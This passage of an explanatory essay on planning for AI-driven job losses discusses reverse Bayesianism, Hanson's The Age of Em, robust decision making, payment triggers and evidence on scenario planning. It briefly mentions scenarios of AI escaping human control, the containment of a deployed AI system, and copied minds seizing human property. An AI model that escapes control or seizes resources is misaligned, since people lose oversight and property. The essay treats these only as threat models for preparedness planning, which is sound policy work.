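$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)} .$$

Suppose an economist in 1995 thinks a factory worker who loses a job to imports has a 0.6 probability of moving away and a 0.4 probability of finding other work nearby. She then realises that the worker might stay put and live on disability benefits, and gives that a probability of 0.5. Under the rule, the other two probabilities fall to 0.3 and 0.2, so moving is still one and a half times as likely as finding work nearby.

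The rule doesn't determine how likely the new possibility is. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine people's initial probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the new possibility's probability is what a forecaster most needs to know.

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule can also be wrong about the old possibilities. In one example, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests they might be planning your birthday party, which hadn't occurred to you. This should raise the odds that they are just warm friends rather than having an affair, even though you were already aware of both possibilities.

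The same could happen to the economist. If workers can live on benefits in their home town, fewer of them will be forced to leave, so the chance of moving should probably fall more than the chance of finding work nearby. The last column of the table gives one reasonable set of new probabilities.

| | Before | Under the rule | If the new idea makes moving less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to another area | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
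| Find other work nearby | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Live on disability benefits | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Defenders can say that the economist first notices a new possibility, which doesn't change her old odds, and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson think this second step is artificial because no new evidence has arrived. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) also separates two stages, but in this version people first revise their view of what is possible and then assign probabilities. That seems closer to what a sensible forecaster would do, though it means she can't update by formula alone.

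Karni and Vierø also assume that a new possibility doesn't change how people rank gambles over familiar outcomes. Suppose a worker prefers a safe salary of $50,000 to an even chance of $30,000 or $90,000. The assumption implies that she will still prefer the safe salary after discovering a way of life in which people hardly use money. If Paul is right about transformative experiences, she might not. Ma and Schipper (2017) found no clear experimental evidence against the assumption, but their participants only discovered extra prizes in lotteries. In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) considers reverse Bayesianism more plausible when the new possibility isn't transformative, and asks why people should keep their old odds after learning that their list of possibilities was incomplete.

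A forecaster can prepare for surprises by giving some probability to "something else". The statisticians Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate how much. If she has recorded $N$ past cases, and $N_1$ kinds of outcome have each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly

$$\frac{N_1}{N} .$$

If a study of 40 factory closures found ten kinds of local response that each happened only once, a forecaster should give about a 25% chance that the next closure will produce a kind the study didn't record. But this assumes that the next closure resembles the earlier ones. For a transformative change, 25% would probably be too low.

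### Ordinary economics for copied minds

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the most sustained attempt to apply ordinary social science to a strange premise. Hanson assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and cheaply run a working copy of it, which he calls an em (short for emulation), on a computer. An em remembers being the original person and thinks as they did, but its owner can speed it up, slow it down or copy it a million times.

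Hanson then applies standard results from economics, physics, psychology and other fields to predict how ems would work, marry, vote and fight wars. *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes him explaining that he chooses the most likely option when one stands out, and otherwise a simple one that is easier to analyse. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

His prediction about wages is a good example. Suppose an em costs $2 an hour to run, including hardware and electricity, and its job pays $30. Anyone with the right to copy a suitable em can make $28 an hour by creating another. The copies compete for the same jobs, so the wage falls, and owners keep copying until a new copy earns little more than it costs to run. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 scanned people are competing and engineers know about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, nearly all wages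 will be within a factor of four of the running cost, which in this example means no more than about $8 an hour.

The reasoning comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought that population would grow until wages fell to subsistence. In *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan calls this theory a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but thinks it suits minds that people can copy like software. Human workers take about twenty years to raise, and richer families have tended to have fewer children.

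Because wages are low, Hanson predicts that ems will work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week assumed that population wouldn't grow much, an assumption that Hanson's premise completely violates.

### Does the premise undermine the science?

Caplan is much harsher in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It. Hanson often argues that ems will behave in a certain way because they are copies of people, and people usually behave that way. But he also expects owners to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan thinks they would choose humble workaholics content to serve.

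Suppose one person in a million would happily work all day for nothing. A study of ordinary workers can safely ignore her. But if an employer makes a billion copies of her, they could make up most of the workforce, and the study would no longer describe most workers. Caplan estimated in Econlib (2016) that at least 90% of the details in Hanson's predictions would be wrong if owners copied such people and treated them as slaves.

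Hanson did allow for selection. He expects ems to be unusually smart, conscientious, religious and likely to be married, because people with those traits are more productive. But the evidence for that link comes from wage earners in today's economy, and the link might not hold for ems.

Caplan finds a similar gap in Hanson's argument about punishment. Hanson observes that employers in advanced industries almost never use physical pain, and infers that it doesn't motivate skilled workers well. Caplan answers that today's workers would quit if employers hurt them. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear of execution made them work hard. An em might not be able to quit either, so evidence from free workers could be badly misleading about ems.

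The physicist Richard Jones has more general doubts about trusting economics when technology changes society. In *Age of Em Criticism*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complains that by Jones's standards only physics, Jones's own field, could be trusted far outside present experience. Hanson has a point, since without any economics we would have no way to choose between guesses. But some of his predictions depend much more than others on ems resembling ordinary people. Those about love and religion require this resemblance. The wage prediction depends on cheap copying and competition, and would be stronger if ems were docile.

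For anyone interested in the human response, the larger gap is that the book says little about humans. Hanson expects them to lose their jobs and live comfortably on their investments. He thinks ems would probably respect human property because they would rely on the same laws and financial systems. Caplan points out that fast ems would live through many generations in a single human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property, the chance over 100 generations would be

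$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\% .$$

The 0.5% is invented, but the calculation shows how much Hanson's reassurance depends on a small number that nobody knows.

Hanson also assumes that governments mostly fail to stop the new economy, although he accepts that strong global limits on copying could keep wages up. His wage prediction therefore assumes a weak political response and can't be evidence that the response will be weak. Caplan thinks even simple zoning rules could slow the monthly doubling of the economy that Hanson expects.

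Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. By late 2026 nobody had emulated a human brain, but other AI systems could already do programming work that takes skilled people many hours. Much of what the book says about copied people's families, friendships and retirement does not obviously apply to these systems. The wage argument might still apply, because firms can copy these systems too, but only where the systems can do the whole job and computing power stays cheap.

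## What is a scenario worth if it may be wrong?

The copied minds in Hanson's book may never exist, but the book could still help a planner if it changed something she did. A prediction helps with a decision only if it could lead someone to act differently, so even an accurate forecast can be useless.

Suppose a city can spend $10 million preparing for a wave of AI layoffs, and the preparation would avert $100 million of harm if the layoffs came. If $p$ is the chance of the layoffs, preparing makes sense when

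$$100p > 10 ,$$

or when $p$ is above 10%. If one adviser thinks the chance is 30% and another thinks it is 60%, the city doesn't need to settle their argument, because it should prepare either way.

The "value of information" is economists' term for the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. If the city estimates a 30% chance of layoffs, it will prepare, at a cost of $10 million. With a perfect forecast, it would prepare only when layoffs were coming, which would lower its expected cost to $3 million, so the forecast is worth $7 million. Real forecasters know less than this. Suppose a forecaster will report a chance of either 20% or 40%. The city will prepare in both cases, so her report is worth nothing. If she is equally likely to report 5% or 55%, the city can skip the preparation after the low report and accept an expected loss of $5 million. Its average cost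 falls to $7.5 million, so her report is worth $2.5 million.

A scenario usually comes without a probability, but it can still change a decision. It might make officials notice that their benefits office would need six months to hire enough staff. Or it might suggest a way to do the same preparation for $6 million instead of $10 million, which saves money even if nothing else in the scenario happens. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how a scenario about a deregulated, globalised market convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations, though that doesn't tell us whether UPS did better as a result.

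### Choosing without agreeing on the odds

The city needed only a rough probability, but sometimes people can't agree even on that. Under deep uncertainty, experts disagree about how the world works, how likely the outcomes are, or how good or bad each would be. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed a method for such cases called robust decision making.

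An argument at RAND, where all three worked, illustrates the idea. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed towards the Falkland Islands, sceptics of combat simulations challenged the simulations' supporters among their colleagues to predict how the coming war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what insight from an untrustworthy model could be worth. One answer is that the model might still help the British choose which ships to send, if the same choice did well under every plausible version of the model's doubtful assumptions.

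Robust decision making works roughly like this:

1. The people involved list what they could do, what they can't control, how these might combine to produce outcomes, and how they would judge the results.
2. A computer runs each plan through hundreds to millions of possible futures.
3. Analysts look for the futures in which a promising plan does badly and work out what those futures have in common.
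4. They change the plan to deal with that weakness, then test it again.

They want a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, as judged by people with different values. One way to measure this is regret, the difference between what a plan costs in some future and what the best plan for that future would have cost:

$$\text{regret}(\text{plan}, \text{future}) = \text{cost}(\text{plan}, \text{future}) - \text{lowest cost in that future} .$$

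The table applies this to a region facing AI layoffs, using invented numbers. Each number is the total cost in millions of dollars, including the spending and the harm from the layoffs, with the regret in brackets.

| | Most people change jobs | Most stay put without work | Many protest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retraining** | 40 (0) | 160 (80) | 150 (60) | 80 |
| **Income support** | 90 (50) | 80 (0) | 90 (0) | 50 |
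| **Half of each** | 60 (20) | 105 (25) | 110 (20) | 25 |

An official who was certain how people would respond would never split the money, because for each response another plan does better. But splitting has a largest regret of 25, half that of the next plan.

Officials can also agree on a plan without agreeing on the odds. If they consider the second and third responses equally likely, splitting the money has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance that most people change jobs is between about 43% and 70%. An optimist who puts that chance at 65% and a pessimist who puts it at 45% should both split the money.

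Choosing by largest regret gives a very unlikely response as much weight as a likely one, so anyone who wants a particular plan to win can add a far-fetched response under which the other plans do terribly. Robust decision making reduces this problem by showing people which futures make a plan fail. They can then argue about whether those futures deserve attention, but the method doesn't settle that argument.

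Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for groups with opposing views. They found that no fixed plan was robust, so they looked for plans that would change with events. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes one such plan for climate change, with a "safety valve" that keeps emissions falling but stops the cuts from becoming too expensive.

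### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

A legislature could treat displaced workers in a similar way. It could pass a law now that pays $2,000 a month to people who lose office jobs, but only if the number of office jobs falls by 3% within a year. The payments would stop once the number had grown for two quarters in a row. The law would also fund the computer system and the staff, so both are ready if the payments begin.

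The main benefit is speed. If the legislature waited for the layoffs, it might need eight months to pass a law and three more to start paying. With everything already in place, it might need three months of data and one month to send the money. Each worker would start getting payments seven months earlier, which is worth $14,000 to her.

The unemployment rate, an obvious trigger, could miss job losses caused by AI because it counts only people who are looking for work. After the surge in Chinese imports, many Americans ended up on disability benefits instead, and a similar response to AI could keep the unemployment rate low. A trigger based on the number of jobs avoids this problem. That number would also fall in an ordinary recession, but this may not matter, since people who lose their jobs need money whatever the cause.

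Triggers can also give false alarms. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending households money automatically when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low for the previous year. The rule fitted past American recessions well, but in the summer of 2024 unemployment met that condition and no recession followed. A legislature can reduce false alarms by waiting for more data, but then workers wait longer for help in a real crisis. It can also make false alarms cheaper by ending the payments automatically.

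Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, are wary of trip wires that would set off a response to advances in AI. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what such a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could have specified beforehand. Sarma and colleagues therefore prefer to rethink plans when milestones are reached. Their argument seems right for AI capabilities but weaker against automatic payments, because a fall in the number of jobs is easier to interpret than a test score.

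They also think support for workers can wait for measured job losses, provided that governments build the system first, which can take years of legislation and administrative work. Security measures can't wait, because an AI model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it. And if AI suddenly took over a large share of mental work, retraining might fail because there would be too few comparable jobs. A policy that responded to job losses only by offering training places would then be of little use.

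More broadly, they advise using AI forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, rather than building a plan around one date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Some preparations, such as hiring government staff who can test AI systems, are useful whether very powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others, such as strict safety rules in the next few years, make sense only if it arrives soon, and governments should say openly that they are assuming this. The advice is sensible, but it gives less guidance if the earliest forecasts are right. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their recommended preparations would then not be ready in time.

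### Testing a government against many crises

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to turn this kind of thinking into a list of what a government should be able to do. They collected scenarios of four kinds: AI that escapes human control, AI that helps a few people seize power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and looked for scenarios to fit each of the eight combinations. This kept them from choosing only the scenarios they found most likely.

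They then listed 65 actions a government might need to take, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each action in each scenario, they asked whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored how well each action would work and how much harm it might do to others.

A government can rank the actions by different rules. A cautious one might count the scenarios in which an action helps without doing serious harm. Under that rule and most others, mobilizing the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. The order changed when the researchers counted only the scenarios in which an action would stop the crisis outright. Containing a system in use then ranked first, at 32% of scenarios, and mobilizing institutions fell to 4%.

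These results are only a demonstration. The team rated 13 of the 65 actions, each at most twice, and calls its ranking tentative. But one recommendation, to decide before a crisis which institution will lead the response to each kind, requires so few resources that it is worth following anyway. All but one of the 13 actions seemed to need preparation, and in some loss-of-control scenarios 12 of them were indispensable, so missing even one could ruin the response.

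The method identifies what a government should be able to do but not when it should pay for those capabilities, so it would also need triggers for that spending. None of the features used to vary the scenarios concerns how the public behaves, which is a gap when the aim is to predict human responses. A cyberattack after which people wait calmly for their bank to reopen could count as the same scenario as one after which they rush to withdraw their money from every other bank, though the two would require very different actions.

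### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

All this assumes that working through scenarios helps people decide, and the evidence for that is thin. The early experiments used students and measured confidence. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to give ranges for quantities such as a company's profit margin. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which looks like an improvement because people's ranges are usually too narrow. But he had no comparison group, so the students might have widened their ranges anyway after thinking about the questions for longer. In a 1996 experiment with a comparison group, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found instead that psychology students who read scenarios became more confident in their long-range forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate.

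Neither result shows whether scenarios make people's predictions more accurate. Wider ranges are better only if they contain the true value more often, and someone could widen every range to infinity without learning anything.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, though the students rated that quality themselves. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a laboratory study with a more objective test, a business game that players could win only by changing strategy partway through. Analysing several scenarios helped players give up a strategy that had stopped working. The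 game is closer to what a government would face in an AI transition, but the players knew much less than real officials would and had much less to lose.

The best study of experienced people is probably *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). Transport executives and officials attended one-day workshops on what to build over the next 30 years and filled in the same questionnaire before and after. In one workshop, 70% of their judgements changed, but their average confidence barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%. In another, 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to 13 kinds of project. They chose the least flexible option, paying for specific projects, 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% after.

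Supporters of scenario planning would hope for that shift towards flexibility. But there was no comparison group this time either, and participants may have inferred from a day of discussing uncertain futures that flexibility was the right answer. The 351 choices also came from only 27 people, so they are much weaker evidence than 351 separate opinions. Nobody checked whether the flexible choices turned out better, and doing so would take decades.

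Evidence about companies is weaker still. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis studied firms in two British industries and found that those using scenarios tended to do somewhat better financially, though worse on some other measures. The sample was small, and successful firms may have more money to spend on planning. In *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (2017), Balarezo and Nielsen reviewed 137 articles and found only one other study of company performance, based on interviews with managers at nine firms.

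Many studies ask participants what they think of their own organisation before and after a workshop. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility* (Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues, 2019) asked people in four organisations how quickly they thought their organisation could adapt. Suppose the average rating rises from 3.4 to 3.8 out of 5. Some of the rise could come from good business news that month, and some from people's wish to believe they had spent their time well. Comparing them with a similar office that held no workshop would reveal the effect of the news but not of that wish, because only the people who attended have a workshop to justify. To avoid this problem, researchers would need to record what each office did when conditions changed.

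Other reviews are no more encouraging. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) found that most of the literature asserts that scenarios work but rarely tests this rigorously. A European Environment Agency review of 52 studies notes that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy, for instance when they contain irrelevant information or lack support from key people. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) described the evidence that scenarios counter bias as mixed. So there is modest evidence that scenarios change what people think, but almost none that they make organisations more successful.

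### Finding out which story is coming true

Scenarios are hard to score for accuracy, and forecasts that can be scored soon enough to learn from are usually too narrow to plan around. In a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining the two. Planners would write several scenarios, then ask forecasters short-range questions whose answers would point towards one scenario or another.

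Suppose a region's planners think it equally likely that laid-off office workers will find similar jobs nearby (scenario A) or won't (scenario B). They ask whether more than 60% of the people laid off this spring will have new jobs by autumn. They think the chance of a yes is 80% in scenario A and 30% in scenario B. If the answer is yes, the probability of A rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 73\% ,$$

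and if it is no, the probability falls to about 22%. The planners also don't have to wait until autumn. If good forecasters put the chance of a yes at 35% in June, the region can start preparing for scenario B.

This suits forecasters, whose record is best over a few months. It would also show planners when a favourite scenario was failing. But the 80% and 30% are still guesses about how the early signs relate to the distant outcome, and no one can score them until much later. The first people laid off might find jobs easily because there are few of them, so planners would learn little from this about what happens after the fifth round of layoffs.

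Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts and scenarios joined, with more conditional forecasts of how different policies would change the outcome.

### When a good story misleads

A vivid scenario can make one future seem much more likely than it is. In a 2002 experiment by Lisa Sedor, financial analysts made more optimistic forecasts when managers presented their plans as a story. In the transport workshops, Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned each expert to one scenario for the first part of the day. When experts changed their judgement of a project, it became more favourable in 63% of cases if the project suited their scenario, and less favourable in 69% of cases if it didn't. Their advice on what to build for the next 30 years therefore depended partly on which scenario they were assigned.

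The usual reply is to show people several stories, as the workshops did in the afternoon. That probably helps, but the stories may all share a bias. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes studies by Crawford (2021) in which seeing a slanted account of current business conditions dramatically changed the scenarios that managers and students then wrote. Balarezo and Nielsen also cite a review of 13 sets of scenarios about Russia's future, which found them too similar.

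Computers can add variety to a set of scenarios. Polyscene, a program built by Abdelwahed and colleagues, uses rules about how events can follow each other to find every outcome it can reach in a few steps. Starting from relations between six countries in January 2021, it found possible wars between five of the 15 pairs of countries, including all three wars that broke out by 2026. The researchers wrote the rules after those wars began, so this isn't a fair test of foresight. And when a program produces hundreds of stories, someone still has to decide which ones deserve an official's time.

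Developing even a few scenarios can take a lot of time and money. Shell needed years of work and a large, expensive team before its scenarios had much effect. The rule about preparing when the chance exceeds 10% also works only if there is enough money to prepare for every such threat. If ten threats each have a 15% chance and each costs $10 million to prepare for, a city with $30 million can prepare for only three. It should look first for preparations that work against several threats, such as a system for quickly paying people who have lost their income, which would help after AI layoffs, a pandemic or a long cyberattack.

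Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, pointed out another danger in 2024, which is that planners who have to choose between preparing for superintelligence and preparing for nothing will choose nothing. He suggests also planning for less extreme futures, including one in which AI stops improving and firms are still learning to use it.

Preparing for the wrong future can also leave people worse off than doing nothing. If a city expects riots after mass layoffs and fills the streets with police, it may anger people who only wanted to know when their benefits would arrive. In the earlier example, suppose the preparation does $20 million of harm if the layoffs never come. It is then worthwhile only if

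$$100p > 10 + 20(1-p) ,$$

which raises the threshold from 10% to 25%. Sarma and colleagues give a similar warning about regulating AI too early. Badly designed rules could protect large companies from new competitors and hold back useful research, and these costs are easy to overlook because nobody can count the discoveries that didn't happen.

Mengesha and colleagues use the British government's pandemic plans as an example of a narrower failure. A flu pandemic topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't anticipate a virus like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios. Writing more scenarios doesn't guarantee a wider range, though. The United States once based its emergency planning on 15 national scenarios, and 12 of them were about terrorism.
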